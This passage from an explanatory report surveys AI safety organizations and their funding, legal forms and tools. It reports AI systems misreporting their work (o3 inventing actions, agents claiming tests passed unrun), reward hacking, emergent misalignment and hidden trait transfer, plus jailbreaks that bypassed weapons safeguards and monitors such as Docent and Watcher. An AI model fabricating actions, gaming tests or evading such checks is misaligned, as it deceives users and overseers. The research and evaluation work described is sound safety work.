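When no exact phrase captures a behavior, another model judges whether the response fits a written description of it. The investigators got Llama-3.1-8B to comply with every request in a subset of a standard set of harmful requests, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with 98%. They also elicited hallucinations 85% of the time they tried. These figures measure how well the search works, not how often Llama hallucinates in ordinary use.

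Transluce's next method addressed this gap, which also limits Palisade's demonstrations. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, the method puts a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit a description. For example, if a search finds a type of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 realistic conversations, and the model misbehaves in half of them, it misbehaves in at least one conversation in 20,000. The true rate could be higher, since the search may have missed other prompts. With this method, Transluce found that some open-weight models could recommend self-harm to users who had not tried to trick them into it.

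### Docent and the records of AI agents

Transluce released its most widely used tool, Docent, after its launch. Docent helps people analyze transcripts, the records of what AI agents did while working on tasks. A success rate can't show whether an agent passed by cheating or failed because the task was broken. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out, but a large evaluation produces far too many to read by hand.

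In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) described how Docent turns a vague idea of a behavior into a concrete rubric. For example, a researcher worried about dishonesty might arrive at the rule "the agent reports that the tests passed without having run them". An AI judge can then apply the rule to every transcript.

By late 2025, according to Transluce's fundraising page on Manifund, more than 25 organizations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo, Palisade and the investment firm Bridgewater. Anthropic used it in its pre-release safety analysis of Claude 4, and SWE-bench, a leading test of programming agents, has integrated it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called Docent influential and thought the field needed more close reading of transcripts.

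The judge is the weak point. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the judge catches 90 of these but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 288 runs, 198 of them false alarms. Reading 288 transcripts is still much easier than reading 10,000, but a researcher who relied on the judge's count would report nearly three times the true rate of cheating. Transluce's 2026 projects for trainees at MATS include making Docent's judges more robust.

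### From open models to OpenAI's o3

The founders had planned to have the public test their tools before working with frontier developers, but Transluce did both at once. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. TechCrunch and Ars Technica covered the findings, and Transluce says its report got more views on social media than OpenAI's announcement of o3. The findings gave the public useful information about a model whose weights outsiders could not examine, but the work also showed that Transluce would need companies' permission for some of its most influential projects.

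Transluce continued to study open-weight models and audited one of them for behaviors that policy experts had chosen. It also trained small, specialized models to attack much stronger ones. In every frontier system Transluce tested, the attacks bypassed the safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Conrad Stosz, who had led the US government's center for AI standards, later became Transluce's head of governance. Transluce also set up the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard specifies the minimum access, transparency and independence that outside evaluations should have. By mid-2026 Transluce was the EU AI Office's main developer of evaluations for harmful manipulation. It was also hiring researchers with expertise in mental health and child safety, two subjects its launch letter had not mentioned.

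### What happened to the launch projects

The investigators led most directly to later work, including WeirdChat, a public catalog of unexpected AI behaviors that Transluce discovers automatically. Transluce was still updating the catalog in July 2026.

The neuron descriptions remained available and had been downloaded more than 12,000 times by late 2025. In its newer interpretability research, Transluce trains models to do more of the explaining. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested whether a model can learn to describe its own features, the causes of its internal activity and the effect of particular words on its answers. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that models have some usable access to their own internals. However,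 the correct answers used in training came from existing interpretability methods, so the models may also have learned those methods' mistakes.

These newer methods and Docent seem to have replaced Monitor. The founders had also planned to combine Monitor with the investigators, so that users could search for cases where deception-related features were active inside a model but absent from its answer. Transluce's list of achievements a year later did not include such a tool.

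### Donations and earned income

In late 2025 Transluce was trying to raise $11 million for the year. It planned to spend 60% of new funding on expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in its computing budget, and 15% on evaluating new models and urgent risks. Transluce competes with AI companies for staff, so by mid-2026 it was advertising research jobs at $250,000 to $500,000 a year, several times what Timaeus had offered in 2025.

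By late 2025, about 20% of Transluce's funding was earned revenue, up from none in 2024. It told donors it wanted to build this into a sustainable business and use donations for public work that customers would not pay for. This approach falls between those of METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, and Goodfire, which has investors to repay. Transluce has no shareholders who could demand a profit, but it could come to depend on customers whose models it assesses.

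## Five other foundings and some that did not last (2023 to 2025)

Donors funded the start of five of the six main cases, and investors funded the sixth, Goodfire. Funding was more evenly split among five other organizations from the same years. Irregular and Gray Swan AI, which sell security testing, raised their money from investors, while Simplex, Truthful AI and LawZero began with donations. Other groups that started around the same time have since closed or been acquired, and they are much harder to find.

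### Irregular and Gray Swan AI: security testing as a business

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs and kept it largely out of public view for two years. It tests whether advanced models can, for example, get past antivirus software or carry out an attack on their own, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. It also helps AI companies protect their models from attackers, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m*.

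In September 2025 Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and reported annual revenue in the millions. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), said the funding combined a seed round and a Series A, so the total doesn't show how much the founders had at the start. The $80 million is about as much as the three main philanthropic funders gave to all AI safety work in 2023. A year later the business directory Startupim still listed $80 million as the total raised, with a staff of 51 to 200.

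Irregular's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, from which METR refuses payment for evaluations. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* describes Irregular's staff as embedding directly with such companies. In computer security, the company being tested normally pays for the test, and this causes less trouble because customers usually want to hear about a weakness before criminals find it. The conflict of interest is greater when a bad result could delay a model's release or publicly embarrass the company.

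Gray Swan AI came out of university research. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon, founded it with Andy Zou in 2024, according to Tool Directory's *Gray Swan AI*. In its funding announcement, Gray Swan credits Fredrikson and Kolter with more than a decade of research on how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. One such attack is prompt injection, in which an AI agent obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or email it reads.

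The company sells automated attacks on its customers' systems, and software that protects those systems in use. It also runs public contests to break AI models. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* reports over 23,000 participants and describes their discoveries as the basis for the company's products. The contests give Gray Swan new attacks that a small staff could not invent alone.

Gray Swan raised a seed round of about $5.5 million from investors including Pillar VC, according to Tool Directory. By June 2026 it had also raised a $40 million Series A, according to FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier* (2026). The article repeats the company's claim that no other AI security provider has such close access to several leading AI companies at once. That is hard to accept, because Irregular has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But AI companies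 do use Gray Swan's benchmarks to assess models before release. It was far from certain in early 2023 that a business could find paying customers for a kind of evaluation, so it is notable that both Gray Swan and Irregular did so within about two years.

### Simplex: a theory of prediction

Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded Simplex in 2024. Riechers had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to MATS. Shai was a neuroscientist, most recently at Stanford. Like the founders of Timaeus, they built their organization on one body of theory from outside AI safety, in their case computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes.

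A simple case shows the idea. Someone has picked one of two coins and keeps flipping it. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. An observer who can't see which coin it is should predict

chance of heads = 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)

where b is the observer's current belief that the coin is A. Each flip changes b:

| Flips so far | Belief in coin A | Chance that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
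| None | 50% | 50% |
| Heads | 80% | 68% |
| Heads, heads | 94% | 76% |
| Heads, tails | 50% | 50% |

The observer can forget the flips and remember only b. Riechers and Shai argue that training a language model to predict the next word builds a similar running set of beliefs inside it, about the hidden process that produced the text. In a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, they presented evidence that transformers' internal activity represents these beliefs geometrically. Each belief is a point on a line if there are two possible hidden states and a point in a triangle if there are three, and for some processes the beliefs a predictor can reach form a fractal, as they explained to Filan (2024) in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*.

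If this holds for large models, researchers could work out what structure to look for before examining a network's internals, which sparse autoencoders don't let them do. But researchers can calculate the right geometry only when they know the hidden process, and nobody can write down the process behind human language. In their first pitch, on Manifund, the founders hoped to extend the theory to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their account, the model infers which of several possible sources it is reading, as the observer does with the coins.

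Simplex started with little money. While seeking funding to build a research team, Shai reported $30,000 in early commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about a fifth of Timaeus's first grant. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) mentions that Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute by August 2025. On its *AI safety* page, Astera now describes Simplex as its largest effort to make AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence. Astera was not one of the three funders that dominated the field in 2023, so a team with an unusual theory could get funding from outside that group.

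### Truthful AI: a group around one researcher

Truthful AI, in Berkeley, grew around Owain Evans, who had been one of Apollo's first official advisers. Evans had worked at the University of Oxford and at the research organization Ought, and was known for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. According to MATS's *Owain Evans*, he has mentored more than 30 junior researchers. Because the group formed around one researcher, it has no obvious founding date. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy described the group as "new" when it recommended a grant of $1,652,076, an amount it updated in July 2025.

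That was slightly more than Apollo's first grant. The money went to an existing charity, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, which seems to have been the group's fiscal sponsor. Apollo and Timaeus also started under fiscal sponsorship. MATS describes the group as an independent nonprofit.

The grant was for evaluating whether AI models have dangerous capabilities, but by September 2025 the papers Evans listed first were about what models learn from their training data beyond what developers meant to teach. One introduced emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behavior, which is one argument for Goodfire's intentional design. *School of Reward Hacks* found a similar spread from cheating on harmless tasks. *Subliminal Learning* reported that models can pass on traits through hidden signals in the data they generate. This is a problem for any developer who trains one model on another's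 output and relies on people to check the text.

This change of subject was larger than Apollo's in its first two years, but it was probably easier, because a small group under one scientist has no separate teams to reassign. Relying on one scientist also ties the group's reputation and funding to Evans. The group recruits partly through the Astra Fellowship, which pays researchers for six months, and Evans expected to hire some of the fellows.

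### LawZero: a famous founder and government money

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for helping develop modern AI, launched LawZero in Montreal on June 3, 2025. It had started inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded, and became a Canadian nonprofit corporation that May, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

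The other organizations mostly examine AI systems that someone else has built, but Bengio wanted to build a different kind. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, without pursuing goals of its own. It would first be used to guard other systems. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, when an AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate is above a set limit. With a limit of one in 1,000, for example, it would allow an action with an estimated risk of one in 100,000 and block one with a risk of one in 50.

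A guard without goals has no motive to help the agent it is watching. It can still be wrong, and a low limit would also block many useful actions. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument for the design's safety, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, so the main evidence for the approach is still theoretical.

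LawZero began with about $30 million, which Bengio expected to cover roughly 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). That is about twenty times Apollo's first grant, and about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all AI safety work in 2023. Some of LawZero's donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, had also funded the smaller nonprofits. A later grant from the Gates Foundation helped bring the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

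In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (roughly US$200 million) to LawZero. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). This fits poorly with LawZero's stated reason for being a nonprofit, which was to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Nonprofit status keeps out shareholders but does not protect an organization from its largest donors. These two want something in return, since Canada's AI minister described the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Bengio had told Axios at the launch that governments might become backers.

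The organization also has a link to METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, appears on LawZero's *Team* page.

### Organizations that closed or were sold

Coordinal Research is the best-documented failure. Ronak Mehta, who had a doctorate in machine learning, and Jacques Thibodeau, an independent researcher, formed their team in an incubator for AI safety founders, according to their pitch on Manifund. They wanted to build a system to automate safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and the system would write the code, run it and return a report.

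They applied for several grants in early 2025 without success, then raised $125,000 from an investor and formed a Delaware company. Thibodeau left in October 2025, and a second co-founder left in January 2026. Mehta carried on alone and spent about $30,000 on computing in a month to improve the system's score on METR's benchmark of AI research tasks. The average rose from 0.55 to 1.62, where 1 is the score of a reference solution. But a friend who tried the public version couldn't work out how to use it. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down a request for $1 million, citing a lack of research experience. Mehta had already decided not to continue without funding.

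Mehta blamed several things, including trying to do three jobs at once and showing the work to too few people. AI companies had also built much of the same software; an early version of Coordinal's system became redundant when Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code. Money was a constant problem. More than half of the $125,000 went to computing and contractors, and the rest would have covered two San Francisco salaries for at most six months. Mehta came to think that a grant too small for the job may do more harm than good, because the team can keep going but can't finish anything.

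Mehta also saw a gap between the two kinds of funding. Nonprofits effectively had one large funder to convince, and investors would mostly pay for security software. Irregular and Gray Swan fit this account of what investors fund, but Goodfire does not.

Invariant Labs, which split off from the Swiss university ETH Zurich in 2024, made tools for securing AI agents. The cybersecurity company Snyk bought it in June 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). In a statement quoted in Digitalisation World's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs*, co-founder and chief executive Marc Fischer argued that AI agents need more oversight and stronger security guarantees, and called this view "deeply aligned" with Snyk's mission. Founders usually say something like this when they sell a company, so the statement is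 little help in judging whether Invariant was thriving or running out of money.

Two groups that did no technical research of their own also closed. The Center for AI Policy started in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, the program that also supplied most of Palisade's first known donations. Its director, Green-Lowe, later warned that it would shut down within 30 days unless it found new donors, because its usual ones had declined to continue. It did close, partly because of hiring mistakes, though its defenders also blamed funders for preferring research to advocacy.

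Arkose held 311 one-on-one calls between December 2023 and June 2025 to introduce experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety. It closed after applying to every major funder of such work and receiving rejections with little or no explanation. Its leaders reported that 78% of the participants who responded said the first call had sped up their involvement in the field, but only 52% responded. If the call helped none of the others, the figure for all participants would be about 41%.

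Lack of money is given as a factor in three of these four cases, mostly by people who didn't get funding. Funders seldom publish their reasons for rejecting applicants. An organization may also run out of money because it was already failing for another reason, as Mehta's account suggests.

### Why survivors give a misleading picture

Coordinal's $125,000 was close to the $142,000 that Timaeus started with. Anyone who looked only at Timaeus might conclude that a small first grant is a good way to begin, since it led within three years to a merger and a $160 million commitment. A made-up example shows how far wrong this can go. Suppose 40 groups start with small grants and 40 with large ones:

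| First grant | Founded | Still running | Successful | Success rate among survivors | Success rate among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| Large | 40 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 45% |

If every successful group is still running, then

success rate among survivors = success rate among all ÷ share that survived

Only a quarter of the groups with small grants survived, so looking only at survivors multiplies their success rate by four. For the groups with large grants, it multiplies the rate by only 1.33. This reverses the comparison, making small grants look better when they are much worse. The same thing could happen with any other feature of a founding, such as legal form or a famous founder. To correct for it, a researcher needs a list of every group that started, including forgotten ones.

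### How many organizations started each year

No complete list exists. One public count from September 2025 covers 70 technical AI safety groups, one of them listed twice. Without the duplicate, the founding years are:

| Year | Groups founded |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 9 |
| 2022 | 14 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025, to September | 5 |

The figures fit steady growth better than a sudden jump after ChatGPT, with the number of organizations growing by an estimated 24% a year since 2010. But the figures for single years are unreliable. The compiler searched with Google and an AI research tool, then visited each group's website to estimate its staff. The list omits Irregular and, as a reader pointed out, many Chinese groups. It dates Truthful AI to 2016 and Palisade to 2024, and gives LawZero a staff of 10 when it had already announced more than 15 researchers. The 30 entries from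 2023 to 2025 also include two British government bodies, a team at Meta and a university research group.

Searching for active websites is a poor way to find organizations that have failed. The list gives a closing year for three older groups but for none of the 30 newer ones. Coordinal, Invariant Labs and Arkose do not appear, and the Center for AI Policy is missing from a companion list of 45 policy and other nontechnical groups. Many of the newer groups were also less than two years old and had had little time to fail. The count therefore can't provide a survival rate.

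The six main cases are unusually large. Without the government bodies, the Meta team and the university group, 26 organizations remain from 2023 to 2025, with an estimated 184 full-time staff. METR, Apollo, Palisade, Timaeus, Goodfire and Transluce employed 108 of them, or almost 60%. Half of the 26 organizations had three people or fewer.

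## Nonprofit or company: Apollo's conversion and the dispute over legal form

Apollo Research is the only one of the six main cases that changed from a nonprofit into a company. Its founders had preferred to rely on donations, but from the start they left open the option of forming a company. In their 2023 launch announcement, they listed audits, interpretability tools and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as things they might sell. They thought that trying to maximize profit from such work would create "obvious perverse incentives". If they formed a company, they intended to make sure it had no legal duty to maximize profit and to choose investors who shared their aims.

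### A 32-month wait

Apollo Research's founders expected to leave their fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, by May 2024. They had not left by that December, when Apollo reported that a new entity, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, had gained nonprofit status in the United States. Apollo planned to leave the sponsor the following quarter, which would have made it an independent charity like METR.

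Instead, Apollo stayed with its sponsor for another year. On January 20, 2026, about 32 months after its launch, it announced that it was leaving to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). It may have waited partly because its leaders spent much of 2025 debating whether a business could serve safety. Apollo had struggled to raise enough from donors. It said it expected demand for its research and evaluations to keep growing, and that a nonprofit would find it hard to meet that demand.

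### Selling a charity's research to a company

A charity's staff can resign and join a new company, but they can't take the charity's property with them, because it must stay dedicated to the charitable purpose. If the charity gave its software and unpublished research to a company, donors' gifts would increase the value of the company's shares. The charity can sell the software and research, as long as it receives what they are worth.

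Suppose a charity sells software worth $2 million to a company. If the price is $2 million, the charity receives the full value in cash, which it must still spend on its mission. If the price is $500,000, the company's shareholders gain $1.5 million at the charity's expense. The people running the charity may be about to own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to prefer the lower price.

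Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that value. This is a sensible safeguard, but Apollo did not announce the price, so outsiders can't judge whether it was fair. A good deal of donors' money was involved, including about $3.7 million in grants to Apollo that Open Philanthropy had recommended.

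The company also raised a seed round to develop its products. The venture firm 50Y led it, and the other investors included Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and Juniper Ventures, which had also backed Goodfire. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but did not say how much it raised.

The nonprofit's future was still unsettled in January 2026. Apollo said it would spend its remaining money in line with its mission, for example on building the field of evaluations or research into scheming. Donors would also continue to pay for part of the company's governance work and research.

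OpenAI's conversion involved a much more valuable business. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have made its nonprofit a minority shareholder. State attorneys general, who oversee charities, rejected the proposal, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. In May 2025, after outside pressure, the nonprofit dropped the plan to cede control, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). The for-profit arm became a PBC that October, with a charter that gives legal precedence to the nonprofit's original mission. Apollo announced no such continuing role for its own nonprofit, and its main safeguard is on the company's board.

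### The mission seats

Apollo's board had three seats at the time of the conversion. Apollo reserved the third, and a sixth if the board grows that large, as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He had been one of Apollo's official advisers since April 2024, so he knew the organization well and was not a complete outsider.

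The voting power of these seats depends on the size of the board. The table applies if every director votes and a simple majority decides.

| Board seats | Mission seats | Share of the board | Votes needed to pass a motion | Other directors a united mission side needs to block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 4 | 1 |

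At every board size, the other directors can outvote the mission side if they agree. Kokotajlo alone could not stop them from selling the company, replacing Hobbhahn or dropping a line of research. The mission side is weakest on a board of five, where it needs two allies to block a motion. On a board of six it needs only one, because a 3–3 tie defeats a motion.

A mission director can still argue against a decision, vote against it and make colleagues defend it, which may affect the outcome when the others are divided. A veto would require a rule that certain decisions need a mission director's consent. Apollo announced no such rule, though it said it was working on further safeguards. It did not say who appoints or can remove mission directors. If ordinary shareholders can do both, a future majority of them could replace a mission director who opposed their plans.

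### What the law adds

PBC law gives directors more freedom than ordinary company law does, but sets few firm requirements. Delaware's law, for example, does not say how much weight directors should give to profit, to the public benefit and to the other people the company affects. It protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it and made a choice that some sensible person would approve.

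If a safety company had to choose between a profitable contract to test models' abilities and a less profitable safety project, its directors could probably defend either choice. Such a company meets the condition that Apollo's founders set in 2023, since it isn't obliged to maximize profit, but it isn't obliged to choose the safety project either.

Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If Apollo incorporated in Delaware, its founders and investors could be among them, but its past donors could not, nor could its nonprofit unless it received shares. The directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they need not publish the report unless the company's rules require it. The board and a majority of shareholders could agree to drop PBC status.

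One reader of Hobbhahn's argument for the conversion asked why a safety company should bother becoming a PBC, since directors of ordinary companies often defend costly decisions as good for the business in the long run, and founders can choose a sympathetic board. The reader also thought a PBC might find it slightly harder to raise money. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, replied that no investor had seemed to care at the seed stage. PBC status is most useful when a company wants to do something it can't plausibly present as good for shareholders, such as publicly opposing the release of a major client's model.

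### Watcher

Apollo's first product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. These agents often have the same access as the engineers who use them, so a mistake can delete data or expose a password. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher in February 2026 and announced a partnership with Tailscale, whose software collects records of an organization's agents.

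Watcher compares an agent's actions with what its user asked for. It can block risky actions and keeps a record that a security team can search. It looks mostly for everyday failures, such as ignored instructions or dangerous code, but also for deception. Apollo later made Watcher free for anyone to install and invited teams that wanted to host it themselves to get in touch, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* (2026).

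The product team works beside researchers who study how to build better monitors. In May 2026 Apollo Research described a loop in which researchers build a monitor, customers use it, and its failures guide further research. Apollo also planned to publish results so that AI companies could improve their own monitors. The case for the conversion depends largely on whether this loop improves safety in the most dangerous situations or only makes a better product for ordinary companies.

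### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

Hobbhahn explained the reasoning in a personal post, *The case for AGI safety products*, which he published with the announcement (Hobbhahn, 2026). He argued that some products can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer and also earn a profit. He used the term to mean AI that can competently run research projects that would take an expert six months or more.

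The most important premise is that customers will push a company toward work that also reduces extreme risks. This is true only if future AI resembles today's closely enough for current tools to remain useful, and if the problems customers pay to solve resemble the dangerous ones. For example, a company might buy a monitor to stop an agent from leaking private data, and researchers could adapt it to look for scheming. Access limits that guard against a dishonest employee can also restrain a misaligned AI. Hobbhahn acknowledged that almost the whole argument depends on commercial work carrying over to extreme risks in this way. Anyone who thinks AI safety mainly needs new theory should reject the argument.

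Hobbhahn also expected a large market for AI safety. If AI does a growing share of the world's work, the people responsible for it will need ways to oversee it. He compared this with computer security, which he put at 5–10% of the information technology market. At that ratio, an economy that spent $1 trillion on AI would spend another $50 billion to $100 billion on AI safety. He conceded that the figure could be far lower if AI turns out to be easy to align. *AI safety needs startups* argues for selling safety as a product partly because large organizations already know how to weigh a purchase against a risk.

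Hobbhahn's next premise was that AI would soon automate much of the work of designing evaluations, monitoring agents and attacking models to find weaknesses. He estimated that it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for this work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture investors would usually provide money faster than donors would.

Resolution, the nonprofit that absorbed Timaeus, is a counterexample because it secured its $160 million grant in six weeks. But its founders were well established, and the same funder had turned down Coordinal that spring. A less established team might still find investors easier to convince than grantmakers.

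Hobbhahn's last premise was that people who care only about profit would build safety products too late and not very well, even if the products were profitable. Someone has to create the market first, and most people who understand the risks work at nonprofits or AI companies. A company that waits for customers to complain also can't prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

Hobbhahn acknowledged one way the plan could fail. A company might start by selling safety evaluations, then find that AI developers will pay more for tests of what their models can do or for environments in which to train them. Its founders could then tell themselves that the extra revenue would eventually help safety. Hobbhahn said he worried about this kind of motivated reasoning in himself. He also thought that theoretical research and most governance work should stay in nonprofits or government.

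A reader who was considering building monitors raised a different problem, that a "safety monitor" might mostly make AI more reliable for businesses, which would then use more of it and give developers more money to build stronger models. Hobbhahn agreed that monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful, but thought they would do little to advance the strongest models because hundreds of people at AI companies already work on that full time. The reader answered that those people were not all building monitors, and that higher profits would encourage more development. Hobbhahn's reply addresses the technical help a monitor gives, but is weaker on the point about money.

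Another reader thought Hobbhahn was being too careful. Successful startups often change direction at least once, the reader argued, so founders should first find something that sells, then use the money and staff to build a safer product. This advice would remove the connection between customers and safety that Hobbhahn considered essential. A company that followed it would depend on its founders still caring about extreme risks, and still being in control, several years later.

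### Luthien, a smaller conversion

Jai Dhyani, a former software engineer at Meta, started Luthien in Seattle as a nonprofit to test a very similar idea. It worked on AI control, which tries to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Dhyani wanted to try control methods on everyday failures of coding assistants and learn lessons that AI companies could later apply to more dangerous systems. A donor fund provided $150,000 to start, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $30,000.

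Luthien (2026) gave practical reasons for becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It had joined Seldon Lab, a startup program that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profit companies. Grants arrived too slowly for a fast-moving market, and Luthien was still waiting for the IRS to approve its charitable status. Dhyani and a co-founder, Scott Wofford, formed a Delaware company and raised money from investors.

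Luthien used Apollo's conversion as a reference but made different choices. It did not buy intellectual property (IP) from its nonprofit, because the founders had assigned their own IP to the company when they formed it. The main product was also open source, so the company could use the code without owning it. Luthien's charter allows for a director chosen by an outside guardian of the mission, but the founders postponed the appointment without setting a deadline.

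In the meantime, the founders' shares carry seven votes each. If every other share has one vote and the founders own a fraction f of the company, their share of the votes is

7f / (7f + 1 − f)

With 20% of the shares, the founders would have about 64% of the votes, and they would keep a majority until their stake fell to one-eighth of the shares. This protects the mission from investors for a long time, but only if the founders stay committed to it and agree with each other.

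Within months, one of them had left the product. By mid-2026, Dhyani had published an account of what went wrong, *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*. Luthien Proxy, the main product, sat between a coding assistant and the AI model behind it, and could inspect or change every message. The design made sense if customers used many different assistants. Then Anthropic's Claude Code became dominant, and tools built into the assistant could do much of the same work more easily. Anthropic also restricted the use of its subscriptions through outside software, so Luthien could not promise that its users would keep their accounts.

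Dhyani found that most of the daily work went into compatibility problems and produced few lessons for controlling dangerous AI inside a leading company. This is evidence against Hobbhahn's argument that work for ordinary customers carries over to extreme risks. AI developers had also built many of the controls themselves, without waiting for a safety startup to create the market, which Dhyani considered good for the world but bad for Luthien.

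It is still only one product, and its position between the assistant and the model caused many of its problems. Watcher avoids some of those problems by connecting directly to the coding agent, but it too competes with controls that AI companies include in their own agents. Wofford kept the company and the product going, and Dhyani returned to the nonprofit and began a research project on cooperation between humans and AI.

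### Pay, pressure and trust

Unlike a nonprofit, a company can give staff shares and raise a large sum from investors who hope to profit. Both could help with the hiring problems Apollo had as a nonprofit. Legal form alone does not determine pay, though, since Transluce is a charity and offers high salaries.

Investors put different pressures on an organization than donors do. A dissatisfied donor can stop giving, but an investor has a lasting stake in the company and usually makes money only if it grows, pays dividends or finds a buyer. Apollo tried to choose investors who supported its mission. That helps with the first round, but investors can sell their shares, and a company that needs more capital later may have less choice about who provides it.

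Apollo could face conflicts of interest with customers even as a nonprofit, because it already took commercial contracts. METR, by contrast, refuses payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In November 2025, two months before the conversion, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argued that evaluators should generally charge a fair market price. Apollo would not accept payment that depended on the result, or grants and investments from organizations it expected to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organization would not take part in its evaluation. Apollo's rule on investment is stricter than Goodfire's practice, since Anthropic is a Goodfire shareholder.

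Watcher creates a conflict of interest that those rules do not cover. In 2026 Apollo looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, two systems that oversee coding agents and do part of the same job as Watcher. An evaluator in this position could gain from making a competitor's system look weak or from learning how it works. There is no evidence that Apollo did either. In October it said it was moving away from this kind of test toward evaluations inside AI companies.

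Apollo's commercial interest has also not kept it from criticizing a partner. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had publicly said OpenAI narrowed a joint project. Apollo had already negotiated the right to explain such limits, a protection that does not depend on whether it is a charity or a company.

Conversion also creates a problem for donors, who may give to a nonprofit because nobody can profit from it, then see its staff and research move to a company. Apollo says in its defense that it had told foundations since 2023 that this could happen, and that it paid the nonprofit for what it took. Luthien said it contacted its donors and handled each grant individually. Dhyani's later nonprofit project has received about $205,000 in donations, according to Dhyani's Manifund profile, so time in business did not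 put off every donor. It is harder to know how many others now hesitate to fund a group that might convert.

To reduce this problem for new teams, Hobbhahn proposed that a funder pay for six months of work before the founders choose a legal form. The money would become an investment in a PBC if they found a product that improved safety, and a donation to a nonprofit if they did not. The funder would know about both possibilities from the start, and a team that formed a company would not first have to buy its research back from a charity.

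## From outside tests to evaluators inside AI companies (2024 to 2026)

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire would become embedded assessors, outside researchers who study a company's models and safety work from the inside. All four had started outside the large AI companies, and Transluce's founders had said they did not want those companies to be the main judges of their own models. The four organizations were willing to work inside the companies partly because they were learning less and less from tests of nearly finished models. In September 2026, company leaders had also promised them much better access.

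### Testing a model just before its release

Under the earlier arrangement, a developer gave evaluators a model for a few days or weeks before releasing it. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4 and lets outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams tested, among other things, whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme, plan laboratory experiments or hack. OpenAI wrote in a survey answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and some evaluators also published separate reports.

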